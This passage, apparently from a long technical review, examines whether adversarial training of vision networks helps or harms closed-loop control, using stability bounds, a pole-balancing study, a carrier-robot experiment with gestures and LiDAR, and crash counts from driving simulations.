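A white lane marking might have a brightness of 200 on asphalt with a brightness of 60. If the machine drifts sideways enough to shift the image by one pixel, the values at the marking's edge change by 140, which is 70 times a budget of 2. If a pixel covers 1 cm of road, the image leaves the permitted box after about 0.14 mm of drift. Even perfect adversarial training on this image would therefore not constrain the slope S over the next metre. Covering the whole lane with boxes would take a training image about every 0.3 mm across its width, at each point along the road and in each kind of light.

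A bound within the pixel budget is still useful against an attacker. If an attack can shift the reported distance by at most A, wherever the machine is, then R₀ rises by A and the bound on the machine's deviation rises by A·G/(1 − GS). In the scalar loop with S = 0.5, the multiplier G/(1 − GS) is 3, so an A of 10 cm adds 30 cm to the bound. If adversarial training halved A to 5 cm and left S unchanged, the attack would add 15 cm. But if training also raised S to 0.7, the multiplier would rise to 7.5 and the attack would add 37.5 cm. Whether the defence helps in closed loop therefore depends on how it changes the slope S, which an offline attack test doesn't measure.

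### The penalty on sensitivity

There is a reason to expect that adversarial training raises the slope for some tasks. It is easiest to see for a linear predictor, which estimates the distance as a weighted sum w·z of the colour values z. Call its ordinary error e. An attack δ changes the error to e + w·δ. Since each entry of δ can move by up to ε in either direction, w·δ can take any value between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker picks the sign that matches e, so

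$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} |e + w\cdot\delta| \;=\; |e| + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Minimising the worst-case error therefore means minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty uses the sum of absolute weights because this is the dual of the norm that sets the per-pixel limit. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of w.

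Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, proved a version for squared errors and for states with several components. Their estimator multiplies a vector of measurements y by a matrix L to estimate the state x, and the adversary alters y by a vector of Euclidean length at most ε. Let SR be the average squared error without the adversary and AR the average with it. Then

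$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top(x-Ly)\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\min} \;\le\; AR - SR \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top(x-Ly)\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$$

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. When the state is a single number, the upper bound is exact and equals the average of the squared formula above minus the ordinary squared error. The cost of an attack thus grows with the size of the estimator's weights, and also with its ordinary error.

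To see what the penalty does to a controller, suppose that the image changes linearly with the machine's deviation x, without noise, and that the predictor reports kx. The sensitivity k is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that reports zero for every image. Let c be the distance that the machine must move before its most responsive pixel changes by ε. A predictor with sensitivity k needs weights large enough to make the penalty at least ck, and it reaches this minimum by relying only on the most responsive pixel. For k between 0 and 1, the worst-case error at deviation x is then

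$$(1-k)\,|x| + c\,k$$

Let m be the average deviation in the training data. The average worst-case error is (1 − k)m + ck, which is smallest at k = 1 if c is below m and at k = 0 if c is above it. So when the budget corresponds to a deviation larger than the average in the training data, the best adversarially trained predictor always reports zero. The danger is greatest when the data comes from a skilled operator, who rarely strays and so keeps m small.

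With squared errors, the change is more gradual. If the deviations in the training data are spread evenly up to a distance d on either side, the optimal k stays at 1 until c reaches 0.5d, then falls gradually, reaching 0 at about 0.67d. The machine returns to the line only if k is above 1/6, because otherwise 1.1 − 0.6k is at least 1. The loop therefore becomes unstable when c passes 0.63d.

Only an unstable machine has such a minimum. If deviations shrank by 10% each step without correction, the machine would return to the line even with k = 0.

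Reduced sensitivity can also make a successful defence look better offline than it is. With the machine on the line, an attack can shift the reported distance by ck, so halving k halves the damage on that image. In closed loop, a constant attack holds the machine at an offset of

$$\frac{0.6\,k\,c}{0.6\,k - 0.1}$$

which is 1.2c at k = 1, 1.5c at k = 0.5 and 3c at k = 0.25. The less sensitive predictor resists the attack better on the recorded image, yet the attack moves the machine further. If the loss of sensitivity is uniform and the engineer knows about it, a stronger controller can compensate. Doubling the factor 0.6 to 1.2 at k = 0.5 restores the original loop, including its original offset of 1.2c under attack.

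These calculations are not a forecast for road vehicles. For the lane marking above, c is about 0.14 mm at ε = 2, far below any driver's average deviation, so the linear model predicts no loss of sensitivity. The penalty matters most where a change of state barely changes the image, as with a distant object or a low-contrast marking.

Extending the argument from linear predictors to deep networks is an inference. When the perturbation budget ε is small, a smooth network's worst-case loss is roughly its ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to the colour values. Adversarial training therefore suppresses those gradients at the training images. But a nonlinear network could have small gradients inside the box of allowed perturbations around each training image and still respond correctly to movement, which takes the image far outside that box.

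The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a two-layer network with ten neurons per layer to estimate the initial state of a small linear system. The network showed roughly the same trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error as the best linear estimators. However, its inputs were a handful of measurements, and no controller acted on its estimates. A direct test would measure S for the same image network before and after adversarial training, but neither Dean and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran one.

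### Balancing a pole from camera images

The perception error a control loop can tolerate depends strongly on the machine. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, varied this tolerance in a simulated cart that balances a 1 m pole. A camera viewed the cart head-on, and a network estimated the distance to the highest visible point of the pole. They lowered this point from 1.0 m to 0.7 m by hiding the top of the pole. A lower point gives less information about the tilt because it moves less when the pole leans.

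A theorem from classical control puts a floor under the noise amplification. If the machine has one unstable mode, which grows by a factor p per step, and one unstable zero q, then any stabilising linear controller amplifies sensor noise at some frequency by at least

$$\left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|$$

An unstable zero, q, is a rate at which the machine's motion can grow without showing in the measurement. The closer q is to p, the growth rate of the motion the controller must stop, the harder that motion is to detect. For the pole, p is about 1.07 per 0.02 s step, and q depends on the height of the visible point. With the masses and lengths in the experiment, the floor is about 2.1 at 0.9 m, 2.9 at 0.8 m and 3.9 at 0.7 m. At 1.0 m there is no unstable zero. Xu and colleagues note that the limit applies to every possible controller while the tilt is small, so a neural network can't avoid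 it.

The study compared two ways of obtaining a controller. In reinforcement learning, a network learned by trial and error, over up to 10,000 attempts, from its last 200 distance estimates. The other method fitted a linear model to recorded motion and computed an H-infinity controller from it. Each method used the exact distance, an estimate from depth images or an estimate from colour images. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed within 15° of vertical and the cart within 0.6 m of the centre for 10 seconds.

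| Visible height | Reinforcement learning: exact | Depth | Colour | H-infinity: exact | Depth | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% | 57% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both vision networks were accurate by the usual standards. At every height, the typical error was 0.03% of the range of distances with depth images and 0.25% with colour images. Yet the larger error with colour images cut the success rate of reinforcement learning from 99% to 1% at 0.9 m, but only from 100% to 58% at 1.0 m. Offline accuracy cannot show whether a controller can tolerate a loss of accuracy, because covering the top tenth of the pole changes the answer.

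Reinforcement learning did better in most settings, but with colour images at 0.9 m the H-infinity controllers succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 1% for reinforcement learning. (The paper's text gives the 31% as the result for depth images, but its table lists 41% for those.) Average survival times in that setting were similar, at 252 steps for reinforcement learning and 229 for H-infinity. The H-infinity controllers tended to balance the pole perfectly from a small initial tilt and fail almost at once from a larger one, because their linear model is accurate only near the vertical. They also needed far less data, reaching their best performance with a few hundred samples.

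Xu and colleagues trained their vision networks in the standard way, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training. It does show that a rise in error can be enough to lose control of an unstable machine, even when the rise is much smaller than the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes in image classifiers. Errors in distance and in classification aren't directly comparable, though.

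### What robustness costs an optimal controller

Neural networks are hard to analyse partly because nobody knows whether training has found the best solution. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, avoided this problem by studying linear systems, for which they could compute both the best controller and the worst adversary. In the simplest case, the controller knows the exact state and the adversary disturbs the system directly.

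The machine from the scalar loop illustrates their method. Add random noise w(t) with variance 1 and an adversarial push δ(t):

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t) + \delta(t)$$

The cost is the long-run average of x² + u². The adversary tries to raise it but pays γ²δ² for each push, so a smaller γ means a stronger adversary. The best controller against it is u = −Kx, and two equations determine K:

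$$P = 1 + \frac{1.21\,M}{M+1}, \qquad \frac1M = \frac1P - \frac1{\gamma^2}, \qquad K = \frac{1.1\,M}{M+1}$$

Here P and M measure the future cost of a deviation, with M including what the adversary can add. Without the adversary, the cost is (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.1 − K)²). As γ grows without limit, the adversary's influence vanishes, K approaches 0.70 and this cost approaches 1.77. Compared with that value, the cost is 0.6% higher at γ² = 10, where K is 0.76, and 4.7% higher at γ² = 4, where K is 0.87. As γ² approaches 2.21, K approaches 1.1 and the increase approaches 25%. When γ² is below 2.21, no controller can keep the adversary's damage finite.

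A little robustness therefore raises the ordinary cost only slightly here, but the increase grows steeply near the limit. Lee and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For large γ, the increase in ordinary cost lies between two bounds that both shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴. They first derived these bounds in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022). The upper bound is small when the controller can easily move the machine in every direction, and the lower bound is large when disturbances can easily excite the controlled machine's motion.

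The robust controller reacts more strongly to deviations than the ordinary one, with K rising from 0.70 towards 1.1, because its adversary pushes on the machine and a strong correction helps against a push. A predictor that must resist changes to its input tends to react less strongly, because a strong correction does harm when the measurement is false. Adversarial training of a vision network only prepares it for false measurements, so it can weaken the response that an unstable machine needs against real disturbances.

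Robustness doesn't always worsen ordinary performance, though. Lee and colleagues also designed controllers for a linear approximation of a pole on a cart, then simulated them on the full nonlinear motion with slight random noise and no adversary. The adversarially robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the LQG controller at all three camera heights they tried, and its advantage grew as the visible point moved down. The LQG controller was optimal for the linear model, which was slightly wrong, and it lacked the robust controller's margin for such errors. When they used the linear model for the simulation too, they found the usual trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, which became more severe at lower heights.

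### Attacks that instability amplifies

An attacker who controls the camera feed doesn't have to stay within a pixel budget. *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies attackers who know the machine's dynamics, can replace its images and sensor readings, and want to stay hidden from an anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when the readings look unusual. The paper derives conditions under which an attack can drive the machine far from its intended state while even the best possible detector does hardly better than guessing.

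How far the machine strays depends on how unstable it is without control. An unstable machine amplifies a small initial deviation, so the attacker only has to hide this deviation from the controller with false readings that show normal behavior. A strongly stable closed loop quickly removes the small irregularity at the start of the attack, which leaves the detector less to find. Khazraei and colleagues therefore conclude that, for nonlinear machines, a more stable closed loop can make attacks harder to detect. For linear machines, whether a hidden and effective attack exists doesn't depend on the controller's design. In a simulation, the researchers drove an inverted pendulum into an unsafe position while the detector's signal stayed at its normal level.

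The result shows what a well-informed attacker could do, and the attack requires access that is much harder to get than the access needed to put a sticker on a road sign. But adversarial training cannot protect against this attack even in principle, because the false images can be ordinary views from another position, and a network that processes them correctly will output the wrong position.

The table compares the guarantees with what adversarial training provides.

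| Guarantee | What it assumes about vision | Does adversarial training deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost (LQG) | Random, normally distributed errors that don't depend on the state | No. A network's errors depend on the image, however it was trained. |
| Limited deviation (L1) | A known maximum error at every state the machine can reach | Only in part. Certified training can bound the error near training images, while ordinary adversarial training gives no proof. |
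| Limited noise amplification (H-infinity) | Errors of limited energy that enter as outside noise | Only in part. It can reduce errors that an attack causes within the budget, but it cannot lower the machine's floor on amplification. |
| Staying near the training states (Dean and colleagues) | A small training error and an error slope that satisfies the contraction condition | No. A pixel budget doesn't bound the slope, and the penalty on sensitivity may raise it. |
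| Stability of an unstable machine | A minimum sensitivity to real deviations | No. The training objective penalises sensitivity. |
| Detection of false images | Images that come from the machine's true position | No. A false image can be an ordinary view from elsewhere. |

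## Tests on a physical mobile robot

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues measured how much adversarial training reduces performance on a physical robot, a four-wheeled carrier that follows a person. One neural network classifies the operator's hand gestures from camera images, and a simple program uses the result to switch the robot between active and inactive modes. In active mode, a second network steers the wheels to keep the robot facing the operator at a distance of about 1 m. Its input comes from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. The study therefore tests adversarial training on images only with the gesture network, and uses the LiDAR network to test safety-domain training.

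### Gestures that switch the robot on and off

To read the gestures, the researchers used ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on 1,825 images in three classes, "enable", "disable" and "idle", adjusting only the last few layers to avoid overfitting. They made three versions, two trained on images attacked with FGSM, at limits of 1 and 2 colour steps, and one trained without attacks. Each network then controlled the robot in seven scenarios, including one with the operator in a surgical mask, one in direct sunlight and one where the robot only had to stay idle. The researchers counted how often the robot changed mode without a command.

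| Training budget | Accuracy on training images, attacked within the budget | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Mistaken mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (standard) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| ε = 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The trials clearly show that training at ε = 2 does harm. The network trained at ε = 2 made 18 mistakes and the standard network (ε = 0) made 2, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two were equally prone to independent mistakes, the ε = 2 network would make at least 18 of their 20 combined mistakes in about one case in 5,000. The effect of training at ε = 1 remains uncertain. That network also made 2 mistakes, but with so few mistakes it could be ten times as error-prone as the standard network, or a tenth as error-prone.

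A single mistake matters on the carrier robot because one misread image can switch the robot on, and it stays on until another image switches it off. In the scalar loop, by contrast, the effect of one misreading halves at every step. In *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, an article on the technology website TechTalks, Mathias Lechner recalls that the adversarially trained network sporadically turned the robot on and off, which he calls annoying in the best case and a cause of crashes in the worst.

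A filter might prevent many such mistakes, though Lechner and colleagues don't mention one. Suppose the network misreads 1% of images, independently of each other, and the robot changes mode only when three readings in a row agree. The chance that the network misreads three given images in a row is then one in a million. But if it keeps misreading the same scene for two seconds, the filter only delays the mistake.

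The count of mistakes leaves out many misclassifications. An "enable" reading has no effect when the robot is already active, so the researchers did not count it. If the network misreads twenty images in a row as "disable", only the first changes the mode, and the count rises by one. Missed gestures don't count either, because the robot does nothing. A network that classified every image as "idle" would have made no mistakes by this measure, but nobody could have switched the robot on.

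### Were the gesture errors transient?

At ε = 2, the seven scenarios produced 5, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3 and 1 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues describe this distribution as uniform and conclude that adversarial training causes transient errors. The counts are compatible with a uniform rate, since chance would produce a spread at least this uneven about 40% of the time if all scenarios were equally prone to mistakes. But 18 mistakes are too few to rule out large differences between scenarios, and four scenarios account for 15 of the mistakes.

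Even a perfectly uniform error rate would show only that no single kind of scene caused the errors, so avoiding direct sunlight, for example, would not have fixed the network. The count cannot confirm that the errors were transient, because it does not distinguish a single wrong image from twenty in a row.

Training only the last few layers may not be enough to make the network robust, because an attack on the image also changes what the early layers compute, and the training can only reweight the features those fixed layers produce. At ε = 2, the network classified 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, slightly less than random guessing among three classes would achieve. Classifying every image as "idle" would have done better, since about 45% of the dataset is idle and no attack can change a constant output.

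This network lost accuracy on ordinary images and did not become robust even on the images it trained on. Its 18 mistakes came from a failed attempt at adversarial training, so they are weak evidence of how much successful training would reduce performance. The researchers also trained only one network per budget, so it is impossible to tell how much an unlucky run contributed to the result.

### The four safety levels

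The LiDAR network has nine layers and converts the 541 distances into one of seven commands: stay, forward, forward left, forward right, backward, backward left or backward right. Lechner and colleagues trained it on 2,705 scans and validated it on another 570. They then added increasingly strict rules, each of which forbids the three forward commands when short readings in the middle part of the scan show something very close to the robot's front. Training used interval bounds, so the guarantee covers every scan within a rule's domain.

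| Safety level | Scans on which the robot must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three adjacent readings of at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One reading of at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One reading of at most 20 cm, all others at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

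The standard network completed every scenario, but the researchers constructed a scan with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot for which the same network commands forward motion. These results are compatible because an attack searches all combinations of 541 readings for one that fails, and the scan it finds need not resemble any that real walls and legs produce during a drive through a hallway.

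The attack's importance depends on whether anyone could feed such a scan to the robot. Lechner told TechTalks that he had never seen the standard network crash the robot, and that this calls the purpose of the extra training into question. The seven successful runs are weak evidence for his view. If they were repeated trials of one task, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% at the 95% confidence level.

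A network can satisfy every safety level by never driving forward, and the level-3 network probably came close to doing so. The dataset contains the seven commands in equal numbers, so a network that never drives forward can classify at most about four sevenths (57.1%) of the scans correctly. The level-3 network scored 57.3% on its training scans and 53.2% on the validation scans, and it failed even the scenario named "plain".

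The change from level 2 to level 3 looks small relative to its effect. Both levels use the same 20 cm limit and react to a single short reading. They differ only in the maximum distance allowed for the other readings. Under either rule, one reading must outweigh 540 others, which may take any values in the permitted range, including combinations that no real room would produce. Interval arithmetic computes the bound from the worst case for every reading at once. Raising the maximum from 3 m to 4 m widens all 540 ranges by a third, so the network may have been able to meet the bound only by no longer driving forward.

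The same limit restricts the guarantee. If even one laser beam travels further than 3 m, as in a long hallway, the scan falls outside the domains of levels 1 and 2, and the proof no longer applies unless the software caps long readings. Lechner and colleagues call the safety-trained networks immune to attacks like the one at 10 cm. For the two networks that could still perform the task, this holds only where everything in view is within 3 m.

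### Were the LiDAR errors conditional?

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the safety-trained networks make conditional errors, partly because the stricter networks failed every scenario that the level-1 network failed. The level-3 network failed all seven scenarios, so its overlap with level 1 was guaranteed. The level-1 network failed to drive around boxes and along a narrow hallway, and the level-2 network failed at both of these and at driving through a gate. Three failures picked at random from the seven scenarios would include the level-1 network's two failures one time in seven, so the overlap is weak evidence.

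All three failed scenarios require the robot to pass close to objects while driving forward, where a rule about close objects should interfere most. TechTalks describes the safety-trained network as too defensive in narrow hallways, and Lechner told the site that the standard network had no problem with the same hallway. But the level-1 and level-2 networks passed the garage-parking scenario, which sounds just as tight. The paper records a single pass or fail for each network and scenario, so repeated runs might have changed the pattern.

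The overall ranking is also less certain than the totals suggest, because the difference between seven successes out of seven and five or four could easily be chance. Only the complete failure at level 3 is clearly not chance, and it came from a certified rule for a laser scanner, so it is not evidence about adversarial training of a camera network.

### The gesture retest of 2022

A year later, Lechner and colleagues returned to both tasks with larger networks and newer training methods, but tested them offline, without the robot. For the gesture task, they trained all layers and repeated every run with five random seeds. They also collected 459 new test images that resembled what the robot would see in use. These images came from a separate source so that a network could not benefit from details shared with the training images.

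They compared three ResNets, with 24 to 58 million parameters, and three vision transformers (ViTs), with 22 to 304 million. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here of 16 by 16 pixels, and learns which patches to relate to each other. Some runs added adversarial weight perturbation, which during training shifts the network's own weights in a harmful direction as well as the image. The network then has to work with slightly wrong weights too, which tends to help it on new images. Whatever the training budget, the researchers measured robust accuracy under I-FGSM at ε = 8. A selection of the average results:

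| Network | Training | Test accuracy, unaltered images | Validation accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

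The ResNet50 results support the suspicion about training only the last layers. In 2021, the network trained that way at ε = 2 withstood attacks of that size on only 32.5% of its training images. A ResNet50 with all layers trained withstood attacks four times as large on 55.3% of images it had never seen. Other details of the training also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to training all layers alone. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images remained high, at 17.5 percentage points.

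Increasing network size did not by itself improve accuracy. At ε = 8, the two larger ResNets averaged 41.7% on the test images, with no variation between seeds. This is about the share of idle images in the test set, so these networks had almost certainly learned to classify everything as idle. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse in small networks and attributed it to a lack of capacity, but these ResNets have 43 and 58 million parameters. Lechner and colleagues report that larger models become more accurate under adversarial training. The ResNets do not fit this pattern, but the vision transformers with weight perturbation at ε = 8 do, averaging 66.6%, 80.0% and 88.9% from smallest to largest.

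The Bubeck–Sellke theorem may help explain why ViT-Large did so well. The theorem implies that a network needs some 359 million parameters for about 1,826 training images of 196,608 numbers each. ViT-Large, with 304 million, is the only network in the comparison close to that size. But it scored 47.2% at ε = 8 without weight perturbation, so it also needed the better training method.

ViT-Large's two high scores come from different sets of images. It scored 89.7% under attack on validation images from the same source as the training data, and 88.9% without an attack on the new test images. Its accuracy under attack on the new images cannot be higher than 88.9% and is probably lower. A stronger attack than I-FGSM might also reduce it. The researchers tried 36 combinations of network and adversarial training, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

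### The LiDAR retest of 2022

The LiDAR results improved much less. Lechner and colleagues widened the original network of 360,000 parameters in three steps, up to 5.7 million, and again used five seeds. At level 2, the average validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.5%. At level 3, it rose from 51.8% to 53.9%, which a network that never drives forward could still achieve. Replacing the activation function with a smoother one, which had helped in other researchers' image experiments, lowered the accuracy of even the level-1 networks to about 53%.

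No certified design averaged more than 80%, the accuracy that Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable behaviour on the robot. The best was the widest network at level 1, which averaged 78.7% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. They state that no safety-trained network exceeded 80%, but this can only be true of the averages. Five runs that average 78.7% without any exceeding 80% can have a standard deviation of at most about 3 points, so at least one run must have exceeded 80%.

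The threshold is based on little evidence. It comes from the 2021 robot trials, in which a network that scored 84.7% completed all scenarios and one that scored 76.8% failed two. Any value between those would fit equally well. The 90% limit for gestures is based on one network that worked at 92.8% and one that did not at 71.9%. ViT-Large, at 88.9%, narrowly misses that limit, but in the discussion of the gesture results, 80% is called acceptable.

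### Do the losses outweigh the gains tenfold?

Lechner and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". In their gesture results, however, the gain in robustness was larger than the loss of accuracy. Compared with the best standard network, ViT-Small, the best robust one scored 5.2 points lower in test accuracy and 88.9 points higher under attack. Compared with a standard ViT-Large, it scored 68.9 points higher under attack and 3 points higher in test accuracy, though with five seeds the test accuracy difference could be chance.

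Elsewhere, the paper compares the loss from adversarial training with the improvement from the newer methods. The gesture results don't support this version of the claim either. At ε = 8, a ResNet50 with plain adversarial training lost 41.7 points of test accuracy, and the best combination of newer methods reduced the loss to 5.2 points.

The second version does better on the LiDAR task. At level 3, the original network lost 31.4 points under the safety rule and widening recovered 2.1, a ratio of 15 to 1. At level 2, it lost 6.9 points and widening recovered 2.2, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The loss was therefore at least ten times the recovery at only one of the three safety levels, and in none of the best gesture results. The paper's closed-loop driving test, run in simulation, gives more support to its pessimistic conclusion.

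A better argument for caution is that accuracy under attack helps only if attacks happen, while a loss of ordinary accuracy affects every user. The operator of a warehouse robot that nobody attacks would lose 5.2 points of ordinary accuracy with ViT-Large and gain nothing. The offline retest doesn't show whether that loss matters, because that depends on how the remaining mistakes affect the robot's mode switch. If ViT-Large misreads only isolated images, a simple filter might make it as good as the standard network, but long runs of errors could still switch the robot on.

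### Later hardware tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the carrier-robot trials, with either the original networks or the better ones from 2022. In the closest later test of the same trade-off, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*) attacked the learned controller of ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot. The controller receives measurements of the body and joints, the user's commands and 208 terrain heights, but no camera images. A second network learned to make the robot fall by choosing misleading commands, small pushes on the feet and false orientation readings of up to 3°. On the real robot, the commands and false readings were enough to topple it.

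Shi and colleagues then continued training the controller in simulation, with the learned attack in 5% of cases and random disturbances in the rest. On hardware, the new controller withstood renewed attacks with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it kept its balance on a wet whiteboard where the old one slipped. Its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s across four kinds of terrain, a change the researchers consider insignificant.

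They also warn that attacking too large a share of the robots in training makes the controller too conservative, as seems to have happened to the carrier robot at level 3. Their controller had two advantages over the gesture network. It was attacked only occasionally, and its training rewarded the outcome of whole walks, so it could learn to recover from a false reading instead of having to classify every reading correctly. The study did not test which of these advantages mattered.

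The later hardware results for camera-based controllers come from robot arms. Defences raised the success rate under printed attack patterns from 23.0% to 65.0% in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and from 20.3% to 48.5% in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The second set of trials did not include runs of the defended arm without an attack, so it doesn't show whether the defence worsens performance in ordinary use.

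## Driving models tested in simulation

The 2021 robot trials produced too few mistakes to compare most of the networks. Simulation allows far more trials. In the driving part of their 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues trained 45 combinations of network and budget and tested each one in 400 drives.

### Crash counts in VISTA

The networks estimate the curvature of the road ahead from images taken by a camera on top of the car. They learned from recordings of a person driving around a test track, then steered a simulated car in VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to render what the camera would see from the simulated car's position. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Half of the runs used new recordings from summer and winter, the conditions in the training data. The other half used autumn and night recordings, conditions the training data did not contain.

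The baseline was a small convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Lechner and colleagues compared it with four variants, each based on a change that theory or image-classification experiments had linked to better robustness. Two variants were a larger convolutional network and a vision transformer. The other two kept the baseline's layout, but one used a smoother activation function (SiLU) and the other used five times the baseline's weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained the models with I-FGSM at every whole-number budget ε from 0 to 8. The table gives the crashes per 100 runs at ε = 0, 1 and 8, in that order.

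| Network | Parameters | Summer | Winter | Autumn | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.44 million | 0 / 0 / 12 | 0 / 0 / 51 | 1 / 30 / 85 | 36 / 78 / 87 |
| Large convolutional | 7.7 million | 0 / 0 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 1 / 14 / 86 | 52 / 90 / 94 |
| Vision transformer | 2.0 million | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 43 / 78 | 68 / 69 / 64 |
| Baseline with SiLU | 0.44 million | 0 / 0 / 77 | 3 / 5 / 82 | 1 / 45 / 91 | 71 / 79 / 94 |
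| Baseline with more weight decay | 0.44 million | 0 / 0 / 31 | 0 / 0 / 55 | 7 / 32 / 87 | 62 / 60 / 95 |

In summer and winter, four of the five standard networks completed all 200 runs without a crash. The networks adversarially trained at ε = 1 did almost as well, with 7 crashes in 1,000 runs compared with 3 for the standard networks. A developer who tested only in these conditions would have missed how much this training increased crashes in autumn, when the networks trained at ε = 1 crashed in 164 of 500 runs and the standard networks in only 10.

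Adversarial training with larger perturbations (ε) also worsened driving in the familiar summer and winter conditions. Every network trained at ε = 4 or above crashed at least twice in its 200 runs in these conditions. At ε = 8, even the best network, the vision transformer, crashed 9 times.

Raising ε from 0 to 8 increased the average crash rate of the five networks by 29 percentage points in summer, 42 in winter, 83 in autumn and 29 at night. The increase at night is small only because the standard networks already crashed in 58% of their night runs. The autumn result comes close to a useful conditional error, because the researchers chose the region before the test. Unlike Theorem 1, it includes a comparison with standard training, although it counts crashes instead of measuring the loss.

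Switching to a different network recovered much of the lost performance, but only in familiar conditions. At ε = 8 in winter, the baseline crashed 51 times, the large convolutional network 20 times and the vision transformer 5 times. In autumn, the same three networks crashed 85, 86 and 78 times. The Bubeck–Sellke theorem concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training samples, so it gives no reason to expect that more parameters would help in a new season. Size doesn't fully explain the gains in familiar conditions either, since the transformer crashed least with about a quarter of the large network's parameters. The two recipes from image classification, more weight decay and SiLU, led to more crashes. At ε = 8, the baseline crashed in 63 of its 200 summer and winter runs, the version with more weight decay in 86 and the version with SiLU in 159.

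### Why a small loss of accuracy can end in a crash

Small errors in curvature add up quickly. Suppose the road is straight and the network's output is off by 0.001 per metre, so the car follows a circle of radius 1 km. The sideways drift is half the curvature error times the square of the distance, which gives 1.25 m after 50 m and 5 m after 100 m. To keep the car on the road, the network has to adjust its curvature output slightly as the drift changes the camera image. The standard networks presumably did this, since they hardly ever crashed in familiar conditions.

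Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to the image, so it may have weakened the networks' response to sideways movement of the camera, especially where the edge of the road is faint. Alternatively, the networks may have come to rely on the few visual features strong enough to survive an attack, and these features may look different in autumn. The crash counts fit both explanations. Measuring offline how each network's output changes as the camera moves sideways could help distinguish them.

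Random variation in training also affects the counts. The vision transformer's night crashes fell from 91 at ε = 7 to 64 at ε = 8, a much larger difference than chance would usually produce between two sets of 100 runs. Each count seems to come from a single trained network, so comparisons between neighbouring values of ε are unreliable. The overall rise in crashes in summer, winter and autumn appears in all five designs and is too large to be explained by this variation.

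The simulated cars in the VISTA experiment faced no attacker, so nobody knows how many crashes adversarial training would have prevented under attack. The experiment therefore can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the harm from this training outweighs the benefit tenfold. It does show that training against changes of a single colour step can raise the crash rate in an unfamiliar season from 2% to 33%.

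### Adversarial training inside a planner

UniAD and VAD, two well-known research models, are larger than models that only estimate curvature. Each uses one network to detect other road users, map the lanes, predict how those road users will move and plan the car's path. Training adjusts all parts of the network together. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests four conventional kinds of adversarial training on these models and proposes a new kind. The conventional kinds alter only the camera images.

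The new method also perturbs the signals that the parts of the network, or modules, pass to each other. In UniAD, it perturbs the images and four internal connections, such as the one from tracking to motion prediction. All five perturbations try to increase the sum of the modules' losses. Every 100 batches, the method also changes the weight W of each module's loss:

$$W_j \leftarrow 0.2\,W_j + 0.8\,\alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{N e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

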